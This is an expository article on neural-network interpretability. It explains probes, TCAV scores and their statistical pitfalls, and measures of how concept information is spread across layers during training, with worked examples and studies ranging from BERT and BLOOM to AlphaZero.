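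A linear probe's score is much less sensitive to rotation, though rotation can sometimes change it. McGrath and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which favours concepts carried by few activations, so a rotation could lower their probes' scores somewhat.

### Measuring the output's sensitivity

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, starts from a concept's CAV, v. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used it to ask how a small step in that direction changes the network's output. As before, g(x) is the list of activations at the chosen layer and h covers the rest of the network. Let h_k be the network's raw score for class k, such as "zebra", before it converts the scores to probabilities. The sensitivity for input x is the directional derivative

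S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h_k(g(x) + εv) − h_k(g(x))]/ε = ∇h_k(g(x)) · v.

The gradient ∇h_k lists how fast the class score changes with each activation. If v stands for stripes and S(x) is positive, moving the activations slightly towards stripes raises the image's zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive.

For a worked example, take a layer with two activations, a₁ and a₂, and let the rest of the network compute

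h_zebra = a₁ − 2·max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 4).

When a₁ + a₂ is below 4, the second term is zero, so the gradient is (1, 0). When the sum is above 4, the gradient is (−1, −2). Let the CAV for stripes be (0.6, 0.8).

| Zebra image | Activations | Gradient | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| B | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| C | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| D | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) | −2.2 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75, which suggests that stripes usually support "zebra". However, the average sensitivity is −0.1 because image D has a large negative value. The score doesn't reflect the size of that value because it uses only the sign of S(x).

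Kim and colleagues mention that a researcher could also use the size of S(x), but this would create a new problem for layer profiles. If a network's activations doubled at one layer and the next layer's weights halved, the outputs would stay the same, but every S(x) at that layer would halve while keeping its sign.

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They typically compute 500 CAVs, each with a different set of random images, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores with those of CAVs that separate random images from other random images. The mean of these random scores, called the null, is often close to 0.5 but can differ from it. Passing either test doesn't imply a large effect.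 For example, if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, 500 runs can distinguish a mean of 0.52 from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture concept had the higher TCAV score. For cucumbers, the picture concept's score rose with caption noise, as did accuracy without captions.

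TCAV is less reliable when concepts occur together. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes. The concept "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably didn't need red to recognise them. The CAV for red was similar to the CAV for triangles.

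### Why the score collapses near the output

In many image classifiers, the final layer is linear. It computes h_k(a) = w_k·a + b_k, where a is the list of activations at the layer before it, the penultimate layer. A step εv changes the result by

[w_k·(a + εv) + b_k] − [w_k·a + b_k] = ε(w_k·v).

Dividing by ε gives S(x) = w_k·v. This does not depend on the activations a, so the sensitivity is the same for every input. Either all the inputs count towards the TCAV score or none do, so the score is 1 if w_k·v is positive and 0 otherwise. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *E-TCAV*. Nicolson and colleagues had already noticed the effect and left out layers with no non-linear step after them.

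The jump appears in the worked example when its network is split one step later, at a layer with activations b₁ = a₁ and b₂ = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 4). The output is now b₁ − 2b₂, so the gradient is (1, −2) for all four zebras. With a CAV of (0.96, 0.28), S(x) is 0.40 and the score is 1. With a CAV of (0.80, 0.60), S(x) is −0.40 and the score is 0. The previous layer gave 0.75 for the same images and network. Averaging over many CAVs can produce an intermediate value here too, but that value is the share of CAVs whose product with the gradient is positive and contains no information about differences between the images.

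Because of the collapse, the penultimate layer needs only one product per CAV, so Aslam and colleagues propose computing the score there and using it as an estimate for the last few layers. This cut computing time by 13% to 32% in their tests. The estimate is good only if the layers have similar scores, so they define the agreement between a layer and the penultimate layer as 1 minus the absolute difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. They report agreement mostly above 0.75 for up to four layers before the penultimate one, but for stripes and several animal classes in ResNet50, agreement depended heavily on how they computed the CAVs.

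| Layer, from last to earliest | Difference of means | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 4.1 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 4.0 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 3.5 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 3.4 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

The only operation between layer 4.2 and the penultimate layer is an average over image positions, which is linear. The difference of means therefore gives the same sign in both layers whenever the example images are the same, so their perfect agreement is not evidence that they represent stripes the same way. At layer 3.4, an agreement of 0.244 means that the scores differ by 0.756 on average, so the penultimate layer would be a very poor substitute.

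The method for computing CAVs can also create a dip in the profile. Aslam and colleagues tested whether "necktie" affects the class "not blonde" in DenseNet121, another image classifier. CAVs computed with the difference of means scored 1 at all five layers tested. Those computed with an SVM scored 0.94, 0.99, 0.52, 0.45 and 1.00 from the earliest layer to the last. The scores of 0.52 and 0.45 did not pass the significance test, so the apparent loss of influence before the penultimate layer probably came from unstable CAVs.

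### Disagreement between earlier layers

Even the layers where the score doesn't collapse aren't equivalent. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if a step along the first, in an earlier layer, always has the same effect as a step along the second, in a later layer. Non-linear operations between the layers generally prevent this. A common one replaces negative activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Adding 1 to an activation then raises the result by 1 if the activation was 2, by 0.5 if it was −0.5, and by nothing if it was −3, so no fixed step in the later layer can match all three changes.

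Nicolson and colleagues also searched for matching directions in ResNet50 by numerical optimisation, but some mismatch always remained. Ordinary CAVs from different layers matched better than random directions did, so they had something in common. The researchers suspect that CAVs from different layers capture different components of the same concept. For "car", images generated to fit the CAVs from early layers showed box-like shapes, while those for later layers showed recognisable sections of cars.

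Such differences can reverse a conclusion. In a network trained on the artificial images, the concept "cross" appeared to favour the class "solid red squares" at one layer and to oppose it at the next, even though the CAVs for shapes had accuracies above 93% at both. To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues defined the TCAV layer consistency score. If p is the share of layers whose TCAV score lies above the null, the consistency score is

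|2(p − 0.5)|.

The score is 1 when all eight layers are on the same side, 0.75 when they split seven to one, and 0 when they split evenly. The mean score over all 69 classes was 0.841 for a small convolutional network trained on the artificial images. For ResNet50, the mean over eight late convolutional layers, 16 concepts and six classes was 0.868. Both results use 30 CAVs for each concept and layer.

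These means are high, considering that eight independent coin tosses would average 0.27. But 23% of the scores for the small network and 14% of those for ResNet50 were 0.5 or lower, which indicates serious disagreement. The measure also records only which side of the null each layer is on. Layers scoring 0.55 and 0.99 count as fully consistent, so a high consistency score doesn't mean that the scores are similar across layers.

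Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, while Aslam and colleagues recommend using the penultimate layer to represent the last block. Testing only the penultimate layer may be enough for a quick check of a concept's effect near the output, but it cannot produce a layer profile because it assumes that layers are similar, which a profile is meant to test.

### Variation between sets of random images

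TCAV scores also vary when the layer stays the same, because each run uses different random examples. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) warn that a researcher might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They measured a CAV's variability as the sum of its entries' variances and proved that, under mild assumptions, this sum falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments on image, tabular and text data confirmed this, but the variance of the TCAV scores often stopped falling as N grew.

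The cause is the sharp cut-off at zero. Suppose an input's true sensitivity is μ, and estimates of it are normally distributed around μ with standard deviation σ/√N, where N is the number of random examples. The chance that an estimate is positive is Φ(√N·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is exactly 0, this chance is 50% for any N. If μ is 0.04σ, it is 76% with 300 random examples, the most that Wenkmann and Garreau used in these experiments, and over 99.9% with 10,000. When an input's true sensitivity is close to zero, the sign of its estimate can therefore keep changing at practical sample sizes, even though the CAV itself is becoming more stable.

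To reduce the variance of TCAV scores, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores of many runs of modest size. Averaging s independent runs divides the variance by s. For a stable direction, they instead recommend computing a single CAV from the difference of means, with as many random examples as possible.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) object in *α-TCAV* to splitting the examples, because each CAV then has fewer examples and is noisier. If an input's sensitivity is two standard errors above zero when one CAV uses all the examples, it has a 98% chance of counting as positive. With four CAVs that each use a quarter of the examples, the chance for each is 84%, so the average moves towards 0.5. Averaging the runs makes the score more stable but understates the effect.

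α-TCAV replaces the cut-off with a gradual scale. For each input, it divides the estimated sensitivity S(x) by τ(x), the standard deviation that comes from sampling the CAV's examples. The score is the average over the class of

Φ(κ·S(x)/τ(x)).

An input with S(x) close to zero now contributes about 0.5 instead of jumping between 0 and 1. The constant κ sets how steep the scale is. With κ = 1, each contribution is the estimated probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior preference for any value. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as an average of s runs and no larger variance, but needs only one CAV.

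Their formulas give the following variances for a single input whose true sensitivity is zero.

| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| One CAV, sharp cut-off | 0.250 |
| Average of ten runs, sharp cut-off | 0.025 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.083 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1/3, to match ten runs | 0.016 |

The version with κ = 1 is easier to interpret, but its score for a neutral input can still be anywhere between 0 and 1. The version that matches ten runs varies about a third less than those runs, and its scores also tend towards 0.5. The best choice depends on whether a researcher wants a probability or a repeatable ranking of concepts.

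Aslam and colleagues propose a simpler fix that keeps the cut-off and computes CAVs from the difference of means. This gave a lower standard deviation than the SVM in 11 of 13 combinations of network and data set. For skin lesions in ResNet50, the standard deviation fell from 0.268 to 0.111. But some of the most stable results were scores of exactly 1 at every layer, which cannot show where a concept has more influence.

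None of these repairs makes scores comparable across layers. At the penultimate layer, S(x)/τ(x) is the same for every input, so α-TCAV replaces the score of 0 or 1 with a measure of confidence in the shared sign of the sensitivity. At earlier layers, it still averages over inputs with different sensitivities.

### Why the profiles should stay separate

The scores answer different questions, and a layer without the property in question gets a different value from each.

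| Score | Question | Value when there is no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled probe score | Can a simple model read the concept from this layer? | 0 |
| Unique detectors | How many concepts does a single unit in this layer match? | Not necessarily 0: a fifth of AlexNet's detectors survived a random rotation |
| TCAV score | For what share of a class does a small step towards the concept raise the output? | About 0.5 |

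TCAV needs a class as well as a concept, so "striped" can have one profile across layers for zebras and another for tigers. A probe gives the concept a single profile.

Probes and sensitivity scores can give very different results across layers, as Nicolson and colleagues found for "striped" in ResNet50. The CAVs separated striped images from others with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested. But the TCAV scores for tigers and leopards showed no clear influence of the concept at the earlier layers and a positive influence at layer 4.1, the last layer tested. This is possible because a probe can detect a concept in a layer's activations even if the concept doesn't affect the output.

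Averaging such profiles would produce a misleading shape. Suppose a probe scores 0.9 at each of four layers and TCAV gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The averages are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.95, which wrongly suggests that the concept becomes more readable at the last layer. The evenness of a TCAV profile can also mislead, because a concept with no influence on a class would score about 0.5 at every layer, making its profile almost perfectly even.

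## Summarising a layer profile in one number

A study that scores ten concepts at 100 checkpoints produces 1,000 layer profiles, which is too many to compare by eye. So researchers reduce each profile to a single number that describes how evenly the score is spread over the layers, or how deep in the network the score lies. These numbers are easy to misread, and two reasonable choices of number can show opposite trends in the same network.

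### Four kinds of spread

Papers use words such as "concentrated" and "distributed" for different quantities. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that some studies of layers analyse what a probe predicts, while others analyse how similar two layers are, whole blocks of layers, or the geometry of the activations. At least four kinds of spread are easy to confuse.

| What is spread | Over what | An example of high concentration |
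|---|---|---|
| One concept's score | The network's layers | Stripes are readable at layer 3 and nowhere else |
| One layer's content | Several concepts | Nearly all the labelled units in layer 3 match "striped" |
| One concept | The features of one layer | A single unit in layer 3 responds to stripes |
| One layer's variance | Directions in its activations | The activations of layer 3 vary mostly along one line |

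Unless qualified, "even" and "concentrated" refer to the spread in the top row. The other kinds of spread can change independently of it. For example, stripes might be equally readable at every layer while a single unit in each layer encodes them.

Several published measures describe only a single layer, though their names don't make this clear. *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy* (2026) defines a "normalized probe entropy", which measures how evenly a probe at one layer spreads its predicted probability across the possible classes of an input. *AlignSAE* (2025) computes an effective number of features for each concept, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features. This number was in the hundreds or thousands for an ordinary autoencoder and about one for the paper's own version. d'Aquin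 (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, arranged a layer's activation patterns on a 15-by-15 grid and measured how widely a concept's examples scattered over it.

"Knowledge entropy" is especially easy to misinterpret because it changes during training. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) found that it fell steadily in every layer of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. But the paper defines it using the activity inside a feed-forward layer, a component of a transformer block, so the fall doesn't show that any concept became concentrated in fewer layers.

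### The formulas

Let S_l be a concept's score at layer l of a network with L layers, with chance at zero and no negative scores. Dividing each score by the total gives the layer's share,

p_l = S_l / (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_L).

The shares add up to 1, so they have an entropy,

H = −Σ p_l ln p_l,

where a layer with a share of zero contributes nothing. Most of the common statistics follow from H or from the scores themselves.

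| Statistic | Formula | Equal scores | One layer only | Depends on layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness (normalised entropy) | H / ln L | 1 | 0 | No |
| KL divergence from uniform | Σ p_l ln(L·p_l) = ln L − H | 0 | ln L | No |
| Effective number of layers | e^H | L | 1 | No |
| Coefficient of variation | standard deviation / mean | 0 | √(L − 1) | No |
| Range ratio | (max − min) / max | 0 | 1 | No |
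| Centre of gravity | Σ l·p_l | (L + 1)/2 | The layer's number | Yes |

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) uses normalised entropy to describe how evenly fine-tuning changes a model's layers. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the shares are from being equal. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) uses the KL divergence with the centre of gravity to compare linguistic tasks in BERT, an early transformer. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) applies the coefficient of variation and the range ratio to TCAV scores. Some of its range ratios are above 1, which this formula cannot produce from scores between 0 and 1, so the paper may use a different denominator.

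The three statistics that use H always rank profiles in the same order within one network, but their rankings can differ when the networks have different depths. Suppose a concept scores equally at half of the layers and zero at the rest. Its evenness is 0.50 in a network with four layers, 0.72 with twelve and 0.78 with 24, while its KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, in all three. The KL divergence is therefore safer for comparing networks of different depths, as is the effective number of layers divided by L.

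Evenness also stays close to 1 for profiles that look far from flat. If the score climbs in equal steps from 1/24 at layer 1 to 1 at layer 24, evenness is still 0.95. For mild differences between layers, the KL divergence is roughly half the square of the coefficient of variation, so halving the relative differences cuts the divergence to about a quarter. Evenness therefore changes very little among nearly flat profiles, and the coefficient of variation separates them better.

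The range ratio uses only the highest and lowest scores, so it is 0.88 for both (0.10, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80) and (0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.80). Evenness is 0.88 for the first profile and 0.64 for the second.

Only the centre of gravity depends on the order of the layers, but it measures depth, not spread. The shares (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same evenness, 0.5, and the same centre of gravity, 2.5, although the concept is in the first and last layers of one network and the middle two layers of the other. The variance of the layer number, Σ (l − centre of gravity)²·p_l, is 2.25 for the first and 0.25 for the second. But variance reflects the distance between layers rather than how many layers hold the concept, so a concept split between two distant layers gets a higher variance than one spread over three neighbouring layers.

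### A worked example

Suppose a concept scores 0.10 at each of four layers before training, and 0.10, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.80 afterwards. The layers' shares of the total score after training are then 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.40.

| Statistic | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Evenness | 1 | 0.84 |
| KL divergence from uniform | 0 | 0.22 |
| Effective number of layers | 4 | 3.2 |
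| Coefficient of variation | 0 | 0.62 |
| Range ratio | 0 | 0.88 |
| Centre of gravity | 2.5 | 3.15 |

No layer's score fell and three rose, but every measure of spread indicates that the concept became more concentrated, because scores rose faster in the later layers. Someone who saw only the evenness might think the concept had weakened in the first two layers. Reporting the mean score prevents this mistake. The mean is needed anyway, because a profile of (0.01, 0.03, 0.08, 0.08) would also have an evenness of 0.84.

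The result also depends on whether the scores are corrected for chance. For a yes-or-no concept with balanced data, the trained scores correspond to raw accuracies of 0.55, 0.65, 0.90 and 0.90. Evenness computed from these raw accuracies is 0.98, so the change during training almost disappears. Guessing contributes 0.50 to every layer, which raises the mean without adding differences between layers. TCAV scores have the same problem.

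The untrained network's scores can also serve as the baseline, in place of chance. Subtracting its score of 0.10 from each layer's score leaves (0, 0.20, 0.70, 0.70), with an evenness of 0.71. This version describes only what training added, and it is undefined for the untrained network, whose scores all become zero.

The choice of control can change the direction of a trend. In OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that accuracy for a word's dictionary form (the form that "run" and "ran" share) was higher at early checkpoints than in the finished model. But selectivity, which subtracts the score on a control task, rose throughout training. A summary of either set of scores should therefore specify the control.

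### Layer profile or gain profile

The gain profile lists how much the score changes at each layer, G_l = S_l − S_{l−1}, where S₀ is the score of the input. If the input scores zero, the trained network in the example has gains of 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 and 0. As shares of the total gain, these are 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 and 0, which give an evenness of 0.65. The untrained network has a gain of 0.10 at its first layer and none afterwards, so its gain profile has an evenness of 0. Training therefore lowers the evenness of the layer profile from 1 to 0.84 but raises that of the gain profile from 0 to 0.65.

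Both trends are correct. More layers now help make the concept readable, but it is no longer equally readable at all of them. The layer profile shows where a concept can be read, and the gain profile shows which layers make it readable. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, proposed measuring gains over the previous layer because the usual focus on the best-scoring layer doesn't show where information emerges.

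The difference matters most in networks with residual connections, which carry earlier results forward. Suppose one layer of a 24-layer network computes a concept completely and all later layers pass it on unchanged. The evenness of the layer profile is 1 if layer 1 computes the concept, 0.78 if layer 13 does, and 0 if layer 24 does. The evenness of the gain profile is 0 in all three cases because only one layer contributes. The evenness of the layer profile therefore measures only how early such a concept forms. If the concept moves to an earlier layer during training, this evenness rises even though no additional layer contributes.

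Gain profiles depend heavily on the input's score. If the input in the example scored 0.10 instead of zero, the first gain would be zero and evenness would fall from 0.65 to 0.43. A gain is also the difference between two measurements, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its error has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a single score.

Gains can also be negative. The invented "striped" profile at step 100,000 was 0.60, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.50, and the input scored 0.05, so the gains are 0.55, 0.20, 0 and −0.30. Entropy is undefined for negative shares. Replacing −0.30 with zero gives an evenness of 0.42 but hides the loss at the last layer, so it's better to report gains and losses separately.

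Tenney and colleagues largely avoided negative gains by using cumulative probes. Each probe can use layer l and all the layers before it, so it still has access to a concept that a later layer discards. The team still saw small drops in the last one or two layers, where the extra activations could make the probe overfit. They call the centre of gravity of these gains the expected layer, which estimates the average depth at which the probe starts to get an example right. In the worked example, the centre of gravity is 2.5 for the ordinary gain profile and 3.15 for the layer profile, which is higher because a concept remains readable after the layer that produced it.

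### Negative scores

Layer profiles can contain negative values, because r² drops below zero when a probe does worse on new data than predicting the average would. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) probed a robot-control model for the robot's progress through its task. r² was negative at the first five of the model's 18 layers, rose to between 0.33 and 0.39 across the middle and deeper layers, and fell at the last one.

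One remedy is to set negative scores to zero, since they mean that the probe found nothing usable. Another is to subtract the lowest score from every layer's score. For the invented profile (−0.10, 0.10, 0.40, 0.40), the first gives an evenness of 0.70 and the second 0.74. Setting negative scores to zero is usually better for measuring spread, because subtracting the lowest score raises the other layers' scores whenever one probe fails badly.

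In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) scored 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or emotionally positive people find them, in ten language models. They subtracted the lowest-scoring layer's score from every layer before calculating the centre of gravity. Without this step, a score shared by all layers pulls the centre of gravity towards the middle of the network, which makes differences in depth harder to see. But after the subtraction, very small differences can give an almost flat profile an extreme centre of gravity.

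The study scored layers by selectivity, which is r² on the real values minus r² on shuffled ones. The shuffled r² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so subtracting it raised every score, by up to 0.58. This can be justified because the overfitting that makes the shuffled score so low probably lowers the real one too. But the adjustment changed where the best layers appeared to be. In the five encoder models, which process a whole text at once, 30% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network by plain r², but only 7% were by selectivity.

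### The choice of layers and activations

Evenness describes only the layers measured, so it depends on which ones the researcher chooses. In the worked example, layers 3 and 4 alone give an evenness of 1, while layers 1 and 3 alone give 0.50. Counting the input as a fifth layer with a score of zero lowers the full profile's evenness from 0.84 to 0.73. Comparisons between checkpoints should therefore use the same layers, and comparisons between networks should use the same number of layers at matching relative depths.

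*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probes twelve evenly spaced layers in every model. Its preliminary runs had measured every fourth layer and reported the best layer's score, which gave deeper models more chances to score high by luck. The final version chooses the best layer on one part of the data and scores it on another. Using the same data for both would have inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. This bias is small, but it affects anyone who uses the best layer's score as a summary.

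A layer profile also depends on how researchers extract the activations. Tikhomirova and Wulff presented each word to the models by itself, in a fixed question about its meaning, and in 50 natural sentences whose activations they averaged. Words by themselves gave uneven profiles with late peaks, while words in context gave flatter profiles that stayed at 80% to 90% of their peak through large parts of the network. Profiles differed about as much between extraction methods as between models, so a flat profile may partly reflect the text surrounding a word.

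### Noise

Random error makes a flat profile look uneven, especially when scores are low. Suppose the true score is 0.10 at all four layers and the measurement error at each layer has a standard deviation of 0.05. The measured evenness will average a little over 0.9 instead of 1. If the true score rises to 0.70 at every layer by a later checkpoint and the error stays the same, the measured evenness will average about 0.999. Evenness then appears to rise during training, although the true profile was flat at both checkpoints.

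Evenness is meaningless when the scores contain no real signal. If a network doesn't represent a concept at all, its measured scores might be 0.02, 0, 0.01 and 0, which gives an evenness of 0.46 and suggests moderate concentration. To detect such cases, a researcher can compute the whole profile many times with shuffled labels. Evenness should be calculated only where the real mean score is clearly higher than the shuffled ones, and left blank otherwise.

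Running a procedure with several seeds, the numbers that set its random choices, shows how much its result varies. Refitting the same probe with different seeds measures probing error, but finding out whether another network would develop the same profile requires training the network again. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty training runs of small language models, reports the mean and standard deviation of the probe score across runs at each checkpoint.

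The result also depends on whether runs are averaged before or after evenness is computed. If a concept peaks at layer 2 in one run and at layer 3 in another, the average of the two profiles is more even than either of them. Computing evenness for each run and then averaging still reflects how concentrated each profile is, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by noise. Reporting both values shows whether the concept peaks at different layers in different runs.

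### Multi-layer sparse autoencoders

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) measured how learned features are spread over layers and found the same problem with single inputs. Researchers usually train a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature at layer 3 is the same as one at layer 4. Lawson and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the activations of all layers of a transformer, treating each layer's activations as a separate example, so that they could compare each feature's activity across layers.

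Their main experiments used Pythia models and allowed 32 active features for each token and layer. For a given feature and token, they divided the feature's activity at each layer by its total over all layers. The resulting shares are like p_l, but they measure how strongly a feature is active rather than how well a probe can read a concept.

Lawson and colleagues found that individual features were often active at several layers over 10 million tokens, but that for a single token, a feature was typically active at only one layer, which differed between tokens. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, because residual connections carry information forward. The following invented four-layer network shows how a feature can be active at several layers across many tokens but at only one layer for each token.

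| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All tokens together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To measure the effect, they split the variance of the layer number for each feature into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a token + variance of the tokens' average layers.

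In the invented network, the total is 1.25 and the part within tokens is zero. In the real models, the part within tokens was on the order of 1% to 10% of a feature's total. The total for a feature was large, averaging 54% to 88% of the variance for all features taken together, and it generally grew with model size. Larger models also had more similar activations at neighbouring layers, which probably explains some of this growth.

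They also computed normalised entropy. Like the variance, it rose slightly with model size, but it fell when they gave the autoencoder more features to learn. The measured spread therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's size, and results are comparable only between autoencoders with the same settings.

The models were already trained and the features were unnamed, so the results don't show how evenly a concept such as "striped" is spread across layers or how that spread develops during training. They do suggest reading layer profiles with caution, because a probe's score is also an average over many inputs. An even profile could mean that stripes are readable in every striped image at every layer, or that they become readable at different layers in different images. Checking which images the probe classifies correctly at each layer would distinguish the two.

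### Spread statistics at successive checkpoints

Studies that follow named concepts through training usually show the full profiles or report the best layer. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) measured nine kinds of structure, from sounds to syntax, in six models trained on spoken Dutch. The paper shows every layer's scores as heatmaps, but its learning curves use only the best layer at each checkpoint. In the model whose heatmaps it discusses, the pattern over layers emerged between steps 10,000 and 50,000 and then hardly changed. A curve of best scores cannot show this, but a spread statistic could have tested it.

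Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, measured how much probe accuracy for a concept varied between layers at successive checkpoints. The concept was the language of a text, and their main model was BLOOM-560M, a multilingual language model with 24 layers. They picked one random token from each sentence in a multilingual set and trained a linear probe at every layer to identify the language from that token's activations. For each checkpoint, they reported the mean accuracy over layers, the standard deviation between layers and the first layer's accuracy, averaged over three random seeds.

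From step 1,000 to step 10,000, the mean was high and the layers differed little. After step 100,000, the mean fell and the standard deviation rose. By step 400,000, accuracy was only 57% at the first layer. It rose until layer 5, declined until layer 14, and then recovered to about its earlier level in the last layers. The profile became less even, as in the worked example, but there the invented concept became easier to read at most layers, whereas here language became harder to read at many of them. The mean is needed to distinguish the two cases because the standard deviation rose in both.

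Riemenschneider and Frank think the middle layers came to represent meaning in a form that languages share, while the last layers still need to represent which language it is to predict the next word. To test this, they selected the 500 neurons in each language whose activity best predicted each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake". At step 1,000 the first layer had the largest share of these neurons. By step 100,000 the distribution had changed completely, with two new peaks deeper in the network, and it changed little afterwards. The overlap between languages grew mainly in layers 10 to 17.

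They also set the neurons selected from Spanish text to the values typical of a concept and let the model generate text freely. The text was about the concept at both training steps tested, but it was mostly in Spanish at step 10,000 and mostly in English at step 400,000. This supports their explanation, although the shift towards English may also reflect how much English the model had been trained on.

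Their standard deviation is calculated from raw accuracies, which cannot differ much between layers when every layer scores close to 100%. The evenness early in training may therefore be partly a ceiling effect, and a harder test might have revealed differences. The standard deviation still suited these data better than entropy would have. If 23 layers scored 90% and the first scored 57%, normalised entropy would be 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. The pattern also appeared in the larger BLOOM-7B1 and in a small model they trained, although the exact shape of the profile varied with the architecture.

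*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein et al., 2023) tracked the centre of gravity for nine language tasks, from tagging parts of speech to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The study used versions of BERT trained from five seeds for up to 2 million steps, with 58 checkpoints per seed. It trained one probe on a weighted sum of all layers, instead of scoring each layer separately, and used the learned weights as the shares p_l.

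Between steps 100 and 1,000, the centre of gravity for every task dropped into the lower half of the network. It then rose until about step 10,000, and the probes' scores improved most during this rise. The tasks then separated until about step 500,000, as topic moved to lower layers, syntax settled around the middle, and sentiment and inference between sentences moved higher. The centre of gravity varied little between seeds, even though the directions that carried the information were very different.

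This result describes only a concept's position, since a centre of gravity in the middle layers can come from either a peak there or an even spread over all layers. The learned weights are also an indirect measure of spread. If residual connections make two neighbouring layers nearly identical, the probe can put its weight on either layer or divide it between them with almost the same result. This choice barely moves the centre of gravity, because the layers are adjacent, but it can considerably change how even the weights are. Separate probes at each layer would give both layers similar scores, so those scores would be a more reliable way to measure spread.

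## Image and game-playing networks measured through training

Most early studies of how concepts develop inside networks used games and images. The 2022 study of AlphaZero by McGrath and colleagues introduced the what–when–where plot. Its results also show that a concept can look evenly spread across layers by one measure and concentrated by another.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. The search uses the network to evaluate many continuations and pick a better move. The network is trained on games of self-play, without any human games, to predict the search's choices and the final results. Its main body has 20 residual blocks, which McGrath and colleagues counted as layers. Each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64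 squares, or 16,384 activations.

Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, evaluates a position by combining scores for features such as material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. The researchers used these scores and their total as concepts, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Each probe learned from up to 100,000 positions. These came from human games and stayed the same throughout, so changes in AlphaZero's own play could not affect the test.

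Many concepts had low scores for the raw input and the untrained network, and their scores stayed low at every block until about step 32,000 of a million. After that, scores rose steeply across the early blocks and usually levelled off after about block 10. For example, Stockfish's total score was very hard to read from the network before step 16,000. By step 64,000, its r² exceeded 0.75 after ten blocks, and it stopped improving around step 128,000. A second training run with a different random start gave very similar plots.

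Part of the rise with depth comes from the network's design. Each convolution combines information from neighbouring squares only, so the network needs several of them to connect a bishop with a queen on the far side of the board. McGrath and colleagues point out that short-range captures can therefore become readable in the first blocks and long-range ones only in later blocks, which makes the average score rise gradually.

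AlphaZero's play changed at about the same time as the scores. Until step 25,000, the network gave all opening moves roughly equal probability, and by step 60,000 it strongly favoured the standard ones. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, examined these games before he saw the other results. He thought the earlier version misjudged material in complex positions, while the later one evaluated it well. In his view, the network then improved mainly in king safety between steps 32,000 and 64,000.

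A separate analysis supports this order. McGrath and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts the network's evaluation of a position from six Stockfish scores. Material and space had a statistically significant effect by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility became significant only after step 8,000, and their effects grew substantially from step 32,000.

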